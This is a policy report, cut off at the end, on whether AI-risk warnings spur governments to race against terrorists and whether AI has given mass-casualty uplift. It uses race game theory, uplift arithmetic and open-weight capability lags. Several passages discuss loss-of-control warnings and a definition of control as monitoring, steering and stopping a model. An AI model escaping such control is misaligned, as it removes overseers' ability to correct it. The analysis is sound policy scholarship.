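# Do warnings about AI risk make governments race to beat terrorists, and has AI been shown to help anyone kill on a large scale?

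## The two arguments and the terms they use

Governments have regularly discussed advanced artificial intelligence since November 2023, when ministers and company heads met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Since then, scientists, AI companies and politicians have repeatedly warned that AI could one day help to kill people in very large numbers. Critics have raised two objections to these warnings. The backfire argument is that telling a government how dangerous AI is makes it want AI sooner, partly to have it before terrorists do. The no-demonstration argument is that nobody has yet shown AI helping anyone to cause mass casualties, and that policy should reflect this. Critics often make both arguments together, although the two rest on different kinds of claim and need different kinds of evidence.

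### Misuse and loss of control

A misuse warning is a warning that people will use AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon. A loss-of-control warning is a warning that an AI system may escape its builders' control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. It lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with ordinary unreliability.

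The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI issued a misuse warning in an open letter to the US Congress in June 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the letter as a request for safeguards against a threat that the CEOs' own technology had helped to create. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, the signatories called it a "real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barrier that has kept bad actors from biological weapons. They asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and keep records for investigators, measures that would not change the pace of AI development.

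On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned about loss of control over AI. He told a committee of MPs that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be accelerating development. It did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace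 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

"Control" has a fairly concrete meaning here. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of its own model, counts loss of control as critical when operators can no longer reliably assess a model's behaviour, monitor it in use, steer it, keep it within bounds or stop it.

The two warnings leave a government with different options. The danger of misuse depends on who has the AI, so a government can reasonably think that AI is safer in its own hands than in a terrorist's. But building the AI first does not protect a government from loss of control, since a system that nobody can control endangers its owner too. Politicians often encounter both warnings together. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, asked in a single sentence about defences against AI-enabled attacks and about systems that advance faster than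 anyone can make them safe.

### The backfire argument

In its strongest short form the argument runs as follows.

1. A warning that persuades a government that AI is extremely dangerous also persuades it that AI is extremely powerful.
2. A government that believes a technology to be so powerful wants to have it before its enemies do, terrorists among them.
3. Governments find it easier to speed up their own development, with money, contracts and military programmes, than to stop everybody else's.
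4. Without the warnings, governments would have moved more slowly.

Therefore, warning governments about AI's dangers leads them to develop it faster.

People who make the argument tend not to state the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it. Governments have many other reasons to want AI, such as economic growth and rivalry with other states. If those reasons already determine how fast governments pursue AI, the warnings don't speed them up, and the conclusion fails even if the other premises are true.

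The conclusion is also only about speed, so someone who wants AI soon could accept the whole argument and welcome it. It becomes an objection to the campaigners if we add that faster development brings the dangers they fear closer, because their warnings would then work against their purpose.

Some people who make this argument are close to the campaigners. Landau-Taylor (2025), whose *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* is the fullest statement of the case, recalls raising the worry with leading figures in the movement as early as 2013. Some supporters of a pause in AI development also warn their own side about it. Many of these writers have in mind a rival state or no particular enemy. The version about terrorists is narrower and also assumes that getting AI first would let a government keep it from terrorists or protect people against them.

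### Uplift, lethal uplift and mass casualties

The no-demonstration argument turns on a term from biosecurity. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the best other help available, such as the internet, textbooks or a knowledgeable friend. For a task with a clear result it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success with the best other help)

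Suppose that 5 in 100 people could complete some laboratory task with the internet alone, and 8 in 100 with the internet and an AI model. The uplift is three percentage points, because five would have succeeded without the model. A model can give a correct and alarming answer and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same answer. Uplift also depends on the person's expertise, since a beginner may gain a great deal where an expert gains nothing, or the reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's capabilities, among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

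Lethal uplift is uplift that raises the chance or the death toll of a real attack, rather than a test score. A large gain on a test can add little to the chance of a real attack, because an attack has many steps and all of them have to work. In an invented example, AI raises a group's chance of getting through the planning stage from 10% to 40%, while its chance of getting through everything after that stays at 1 in 1,000. On a test of planning, the uplift is 30 percentage points, which looks enormous, but the chance of a completed attack rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. If a completed attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths per attempt rises from one to four. It is therefore true both that the change in probability is tiny, as a sceptic might say, and that the expected death toll has quadrupled, as a worried official might say.

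Real values for these numbers are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, points to patchy biological data and to the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. The organisation cautions policymakers against assuming either that impressive output from a model amounts to real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last.

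In this report, "mass casualties" means at least a hundred deaths from one attack by a non-state actor, which is a terrorist group, cult, militia or individual acting without a government's authority. If the attack spreads a disease, later deaths from it count too. The threshold is a convention, and other writers set it elsewhere. If it were ten deaths, many shootings and vehicle attacks would qualify, and a gunman who got useful advice from a chatbot might refute the no-demonstration argument, though his case would reveal little about the weapons that the warnings describe. No terrorist attack in history has killed ten thousand people, so with a threshold that high, the lack of an attack involving AI would mean very little. The definition also excludes armies, because whether states have killed on this scale with the help of AI is a serious question but a separate one from whether AI puts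 such power within reach of terrorists.

### The no-demonstration argument

With those terms in place, the second argument goes like this.

1. Nobody has shown that AI helped a non-state actor to carry out an attack that caused mass casualties.
2. High test scores, and good results in a supervised laboratory, show at most that AI helps with part of the work. They do not show lethal uplift, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make a weapon that works and use it without being caught.
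3. Governments should fit costly measures, whether limits on AI or a race to build it, to harms that someone has demonstrated and not to harms that people can imagine.

Governments should not yet treat AI as a proven means of mass killing. Current evidence does not justify either the alarm about AI risk or the race to beat terrorists.

Terrorism scholars are prominent among those who argue this way. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, accept that terrorists already use AI and that it speeds up some of their work, especially propaganda. But they find "limited evidence" that it makes terrorists significantly more capable, and they expect attackers to keep preferring tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, similarly argues that AI will not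 transform terrorism overnight and is more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. Computer Weekly reported that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has called it an open question how much current systems will help terror groups in practice. Lawson (2026), who has also written a book on exaggerated talk of cyberattack, argues more combatively in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that talk of AI doom is distracting officials from likelier threats.

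Many of the people who issue warnings would grant the first premise. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats such an attack as credible, but its title places it in the future. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants defences in place before AI-enabled biological weapons become "demonstrably effective". The main disagreement is over the other two premises, especially how long governments should wait before acting. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

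### Frontier models and open-weight models

Whether a non-state actor could get uplift from AI depends partly on which models it can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies usually run their frontier models on their own computers, and customers send in questions. This lets the company watch for suspicious use, close accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

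An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Once a developer has published them, it cannot see what people do with the model or take it back, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, but they come up often in discussions of terrorism because they suit someone who wants privacy. A frontier model can also be open-weight if its developer publishes the weights.

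### Why biology dominates the discussion

Biological weapons get most of the attention in misuse warnings, mainly because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released. When it does, the death toll no longer depends on the number of attackers or the amount of material they have. Language models also supply knowledge, which matters more for a biological weapon than for a nuclear one, where the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. Developers cannot simply leave the subject out, because the same knowledge has good uses. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher as saying that information for making a vaccine can also be used to "create a bioweapon".

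Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists identified two separate effects. General-purpose models may lower the barriers for many people with little training, while specialised biological design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt. A safeguard against untrained people may have no effect on skilled ones.

Cyberattack usually comes next. In September 2026 Philip Bobbitt, a former US national security official whom Lawson quotes and disagrees with, named two looming dangers from AI, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a biological attack by a small group or even one person. AI's skill at hacking is easier to test than its skill in biology because hacking takes place entirely on a computer. But a cyberattack is a less direct way to kill a hundred people, since it would have to disrupt something like a hospital or a power grid.

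Guns, explosives and vehicles get the least attention in the debate, although terrorists use them far more often than weapons of mass destruction. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that American AI companies and officials are so focused on weapons of mass destruction that they may overlook more probable dangers. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects AI, together with better robotics and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. Such attacks could do serious harm without any one of them causing mass casualties.

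### Why one argument can hold without the other

The backfire argument is about how governments react to warnings, and the no-demonstration argument is about what AI can do. A false warning can start a race as easily as a true one if ministers believe it. None of the backfire argument's four premises depends on whether AI has ever helped a terrorist.

Evidence against one of these arguments need not weaken the other. If investigators traced a mass-casualty attack to help from an AI model, that would refute the no-demonstration argument but not the backfire argument, which might even become stronger because governments would have proof of how powerful the technology is. If governments met every warning with strict limits and slower programmes, the backfire argument would be wrong, but this would not change the record of what AI had helped terrorists to do.

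One can also accept both arguments and think that governments are racing out of fear of something that has not happened. Glazzard and colleagues come close to this view. They warn that speculation about terrorists and new technology can push decision-makers into counter-productive acts, and they cite the role such fears played in the case for invading Iraq in 2003. But they are concerned with wasted resources and bad decisions in general, and do not claim that warnings speed up the development of AI.

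The arguments also lead to different advice. Under the no-demonstration argument, people can warn governments as long as they keep to what the evidence supports. The backfire argument applies even to accurate warnings, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to stay quiet about a real danger, or to choose their words very carefully.

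## How a warning could lead a government to speed up

The backfire argument holds only if a government goes through roughly five steps. Its officials must hear the warning, believe that AI is extremely powerful, decide that they can manage the danger themselves, fear that someone else will get it first, and fund a programme to get it sooner.

Any of these steps can fail. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, and officials had a 70% chance of hearing the warning at all, a given government would speed up only about 17% of the time. But many governments hear the same warnings, and one is enough to start a race. If five governments acted independently, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would speed up. The others would then have a rival to worry about, whatever they had made of the warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,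 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar problem as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

The strangest step in the backfire argument is that officials discount AI's dangers while taking its power seriously. If they believed the whole warning, they would have a strong reason not to race. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction, since they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. Such officials would overlook the danger of losing control, but they would also see no benefit worth racing for.

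Officials can believe that AI is powerful and still discount the risk of losing control of it. They can watch a model write software or find a security flaw, but nobody can demonstrate a loss of control large enough to end a state. They may also trust their own engineers more than foreign ones. They can accept almost all of a warning about misuse and still want to speed up, because the danger comes from other people having the technology.

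### Earlier versions of the worry

In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". One reason they gave, in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, was that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations", because each wants to benefit from AI and control it. They added that it suits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The passage gives no example of a government that sped up because of doomsday talk, but Price and Connelly noted in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), a reply to the editorial, that the question of existential risk had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

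*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of describing AI as a race between countries, as well as the risks of a real race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It also explores other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together. Calling AI a race is different from warning that it is dangerous, and a speaker can do either alone, but one who wants a government's attention may well do both.

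Rendall and colleagues quote a later conclusion of Ó hÉigeartaigh's that the story of China racing towards superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in competitive policies. If they are right, people who want faster AI development are already telling governments to fear a rival, and would continue even if campaigners stopped their warnings. That weakens the backfire argument's claim that governments would have moved more slowly without the warnings.

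### Landau-Taylor's evidence from the AI companies

Landau-Taylor relies mainly on what happened when campaigners warned technology entrepreneurs about AI. He traces three leading AI companies back to the campaigners' movement. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation for studying the dangers of superintelligence. Thiel was a donor to the institute, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a group worried about AI, and helped to found OpenAI months later. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, citing the movement's ideas about safety.

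The movement also supplied AI companies with money and staff. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder close to the movement, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. From 2015 the movement's leaders invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences, and they began to criticise those companies publicly only in 2022. Landau-Taylor reports that some leading figures have since said they regret helping to launch the companies.

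He expects the same thing to happen with governments. If campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, he writes, the government will "drive research and development for military purposes", as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. He argues that the campaigners' strategy therefore fails by their own standards. He does not share their fears, and sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon.

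The personal connections are good evidence that warnings inspired some founders. They are weaker evidence that warnings sped up AI as a whole, because they do not show how quickly the field would have moved if these founders had never heard of the danger. Other researchers and investors might have started similar companies a little later.

Landau-Taylor also says that the one flaw in the original "arms race" argument was that it was "too grandiose". He and others had imagined researchers racing to beat credible foreign projects, as in the Space Race, but the race that came was between American companies competing for profit. This admission matters more than he suggests, because his evidence is about entrepreneurs who saw an opportunity, while he is predicting how states will act when they see a threat.

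Founders and governments also differ in other ways. If ten thousand people hear a warning and five of them decide to build the technology, those five can start a company even if everyone else disagrees. A government usually needs a budget and the consent of many people who were never enthusiasts. It can also forbid dangerous work, license it or negotiate a treaty, which a founder cannot do. But a government that fears for its security does not need the programme to make a profit, and it can keep funding the work long after investors would have given up.

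Even his forecast is less clearly about speed than the rest of his essay. He writes that regulation would "just shift the same AI research" from companies to the government, most likely to the military, with the same people doing it. Changing employers does not make researchers work faster. The acceleration would have to come from extra money, computing power or urgency, and the companies already have plenty of all three. A frightened government could also fund safety research, where budgets are much smaller and public money would go further.

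### When going fast pays

Suppose that a government has to choose between a fast programme and a careful one. Going fast pays when

(gain in the chance of being first × value of being first) > (added chance of disaster × loss in a disaster)

All four quantities are the government's own estimates, so a warning can change the decision even if nothing else changes. In the invented example below, going fast raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 5. Being first has a value of 100, and a disaster has a value of -300.

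| What the government believes | Benefit of speed | Cost of speed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | Fast |
| A misuse warning doubles the value of being first | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | Fast |
| A loss-of-control warning raises the added risk to 0.15 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.15 × 300 = 45 | Careful |
| Both warnings | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.15 × 300 = 45 | Careful, narrowly |
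| Both, but officials accept only half the increase in risk | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.10 × 300 = 30 | Fast |

The last row illustrates the backfire argument with numbers. Campaigners give a warning that should slow the government down, and officials believe everything it implies about AI's power but only half of what it implies about the danger. A loss-of-control warning alone can have this effect, because a system that could escape its builders' control must also be very capable.

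In this example the government was going to go fast anyway, so the misuse warning gives it a stronger reason but does not change its choice. With the other numbers fixed, going fast is the better choice once being first is worth more than 75. A warning that doubles this value therefore changes the decision from careful to fast only for governments that started between 37.5 and 75. The warning might still lead a government that was already racing to spend more, or to keep racing for longer despite later evidence of danger.

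A misuse warning can also give a government a reason to go carefully. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), counts the misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction among the risks of going fast. If officials think a hurried programme would leak or spread to terrorists, the warning makes speed look riskier. In the example, another five percentage points of disaster risk makes the comparison 20 against 30, and the government goes carefully.

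### What a rival changes

The simple rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Abraham and colleagues turn it into a game between two countries that are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Any acceleration, by either country, imposes a cost c on both. When its rival is going slowly, a country gains by accelerating if

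(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

When x is 0.3, A − B is 100 and c is 15, the gain from accelerating is 20, which is more than c, as in the first row of the table. Each country then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. But if both accelerate, each has the same 50% chance of being first as if neither had, and each is 15 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had held back.

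If a loss-of-control warning raises c to 45, both countries going slowly becomes a stable outcome, because neither gains by speeding up alone. But both going fast is also stable. Once one country has sped up, the other faces the full danger whether it hurries or not, so it may as well try to win. Even a thoroughly frightened government would therefore speed up if it expected its rival to. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on assuming a second racer adds no further risk.

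A country's choice also depends on how soon it expects AGI. In another version of the game, the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose acceleration still has the net benefit of 5 from the first row of the table. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will hold back as long as careful development earns at least about 0.6 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 5 more. A warning that AGI is close therefore strengthens the case for racing if the benefits of speed already exceed the costs, and the case for restraint if the costs are greater.

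### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how much safety competing teams would give up. The teams could be companies or countries. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster.

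A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the model's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

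A team that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would affect who wins. If it is taking full precautions, giving up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by only half a point, and the extra danger cancels that benefit. When the teams can see each other's progress, a close race tempts the follower to win by being reckless, so the leader cuts its own safety until the follower would gain nothing by trying. At full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. The winner can take full precautions only if its lead is 1 or more.

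A warning could affect this race in two ways. If it makes a government more afraid of a rival's success, it raises e, and with full information, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%. If it includes news, true or not, that a rival has nearly caught up, it gives the government the information that makes close competitors reckless.

That second effect depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its model has two states and includes "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 50.

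Information about a rival now has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less and take more care, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Unless decisiveness is high, the calming effect is larger, and a race is safer when everybody's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American atomic bomb project, in which the government put speed before safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

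They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low when it requires searching through many ideas. AI could be either, because companies make much of their progress by scaling up known methods, but nobody knows what the last steps to superintelligence would involve. This matters for any attempt to stop a race by agreement, because countries cannot check on each other without learning something about each other's capabilities.

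### A race that nobody survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. A government that agrees has nothing to gain from building it first, and so no reason to hurry.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. They start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If those supporters are right, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat the world's armies would endanger the state that built it. An advantage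 that large also implies very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country as well.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so the practical problem is verifying that the other is holding back. They think this problem is solvable because a project to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI development.

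This argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. A government that wants AI for economic growth, better intelligence or an edge over terrorists does not need superintelligence or a decisive advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without joining this race.

They also describe a case in which a state races despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Suppose it also regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. To change its mind, someone would have to persuade it that its risk of losing control is above 20%, or that China would hold back too.

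*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how afraid states have to be before they stop racing. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to maximise safety. A state that pauses can still win if it is far enough ahead or lucky.

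For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about whether either can succeed, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe would be less than about 0.76 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Between 0.76 and about 2.2 times, each will pause if the other does. Above 2.2, each will pause even if the other races, which never happens in RAND's game. In the paper's model, the chance of catastrophe depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful state can still do some good by winning. When the states are more certain about what it takes to win, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

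Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction would probably put its cost well above all of these figures, but leaders may not see it that way. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states act on the cost they perceive, and they leave the case where two states perceive it differently for later work. They also point out that the people in government have shorter time horizons than the nation's. A party facing an election may prefer a policy that brings benefits soon, even if the long-term risks to the country outweigh them.

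Leaders could also accept that the danger applies to them and take the risk anyway. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton, cited by Katzke and Futerman, took the opposite view of the first atomic test. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity.

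A warning that humans could lose control of AI can become an argument for developing it faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because it could then use some of its lead to make AI safe. An official who accepts this reasoning believes AI is both powerful and dangerous, and funds the programme because of the danger. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not go to war to prevent its own defeat. The plan also depends on the American government choosing to use its lead for safety, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims.

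## Whether being first would stop terrorists

In the race models of Abraham and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues, the rivals build AI themselves. Terrorist groups do not train frontier models. Training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a large technical staff. If terrorists were a government's only rival, the government would get every new capability first, however slowly it worked. Going faster would not raise its chance of being first, so under the simple decision rule, speed would add risk without any benefit.

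Building a capability first does not keep it from anyone else, either. Terrorists can wait for somebody to build it and then obtain it.

### How terrorists get AI

A terrorist group can use a commercial AI service as an ordinary customer. It can buy access to a model through a reseller, which may know less about its customers than the developer would. It can also steal a model's files, get them from someone who stole them, or download an open-weight model.

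The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and non-state actors gaining access to it. It varies by route. Through a commercial service, the lag can be close to zero, because the public gets the model on the day of release and only the developer's safeguards restrict its use. A thief might take a model before its release. Open-weight models usually arrive some months after the closed models they match. A group needs only one route, so the quickest one that works determines the lag.

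### A timeline

Suppose that a capability appears in a frontier model at time T. Defenders need D months to turn it into protection, for example by using it to find and repair flaws in software. Attackers get it after a diffusion lag of G months. Protection is ready at T + D and the attackers are ready at T + G, so

months of exposure = (T + D) − (T + G) = D − G

If G is longer than D, people are not exposed. If D is 12 months and G is 6, they are exposed for six months. If a government brings T forward by a year, they are still exposed for six months, but a year sooner.

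This assumes that terrorists get the capability from the developers whom the government is speeding up. They may instead get it from a foreign developer that works to its own schedule. In that case, changing T doesn't change when the attackers get the capability, so each month the government gains shortens the exposure by a month. This possibility is the best reason to think that speed could protect people from terrorists.

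In practice, attackers would use whichever source came first. In month 18 of the invented example below, a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model with the capability. D is again 12 months, and home developers' models reach attackers after 6 months unless somebody keeps them secure.

| Home developers reach the capability | Attackers get it | Protection is ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
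| Month 18 | Month 18, from the foreign model | Month 30 | 12 |
| Month 12 | Month 18, from either | Month 24 | 6 |
| Month 6 | Month 12, from a home model | Month 18 | 6 |
| Month 6, with home models kept secure | Month 18, from the foreign model | Month 18 | 0 |

Moving from month 18 to month 12 halves the exposure. Moving to month 6 leaves the exposure unchanged and gives attackers the capability six months sooner, because home models have become their earliest source. The exposure disappears only if the government has a lead of at least D months and keeps attackers from getting its own developers' models.

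The foreign schedule may also depend on the government's own. Developers read each other's research, and some train their models on the output of a competitor's (distillation). If the foreign date comes half a month sooner for every month the government gains, speeding up helps half as much as the table suggests.

### How far open-weight models trail

As of December 8, 2026, the best estimate is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most capable closed models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute published this estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and judged in December that the gap had "broadly held".

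For the July estimate, the institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. It got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

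The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets similar results. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On general capability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026.

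The true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open-weight models because it did not try to get the most out of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so these figures do not estimate the lag in biology. After a model is published, a terrorist group still has to want it, run it and learn to use it well, which makes the real lag longer than the measured one.

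In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If Chinese developers had kept to a fixed pace, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened, but eight months later it was about the same. Attackers therefore seem to be getting these abilities sooner as the leading models improve. The evidence covers only a few models, and better chips or shared research could have sped up everyone at once. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a faster American programme would have no effect on when foreign developers reach the same abilities.

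### Lengthening the lag

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states cooperate to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Great powers can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so the paper recommends limiting what they can do, as states have long done by restricting access to enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

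Under their plan, governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, record where each chip goes and inspect the buyers. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft by outsiders and staff, and build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these safeguards to the checks that DNA suppliers make on their orders.

Protecting the weights prevents theft, and safeguards make commercial services less useful to an attacker. Chip controls can stop a group from training a large model or running one on a large scale, but they do less to stop it from using smaller models that anyone can download. In August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best models.

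With an open-weight model, the developer's decision to publish matters more than anything a government does afterwards. The leading developers of these models are now Chinese. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but it had published the weights by September. The American government can delay attackers by securing American models, but only until a Chinese developer publishes a comparable one.

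That makes cooperation with China valuable, and a race could make it harder to get. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Much like Katzke and Futerman, they expect that China would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They accept other kinds of competition, and want states to build chips at home and adopt AI in their armed forces. But they think rival states share an interest in stopping terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear material from them.

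### Giving defenders a head start

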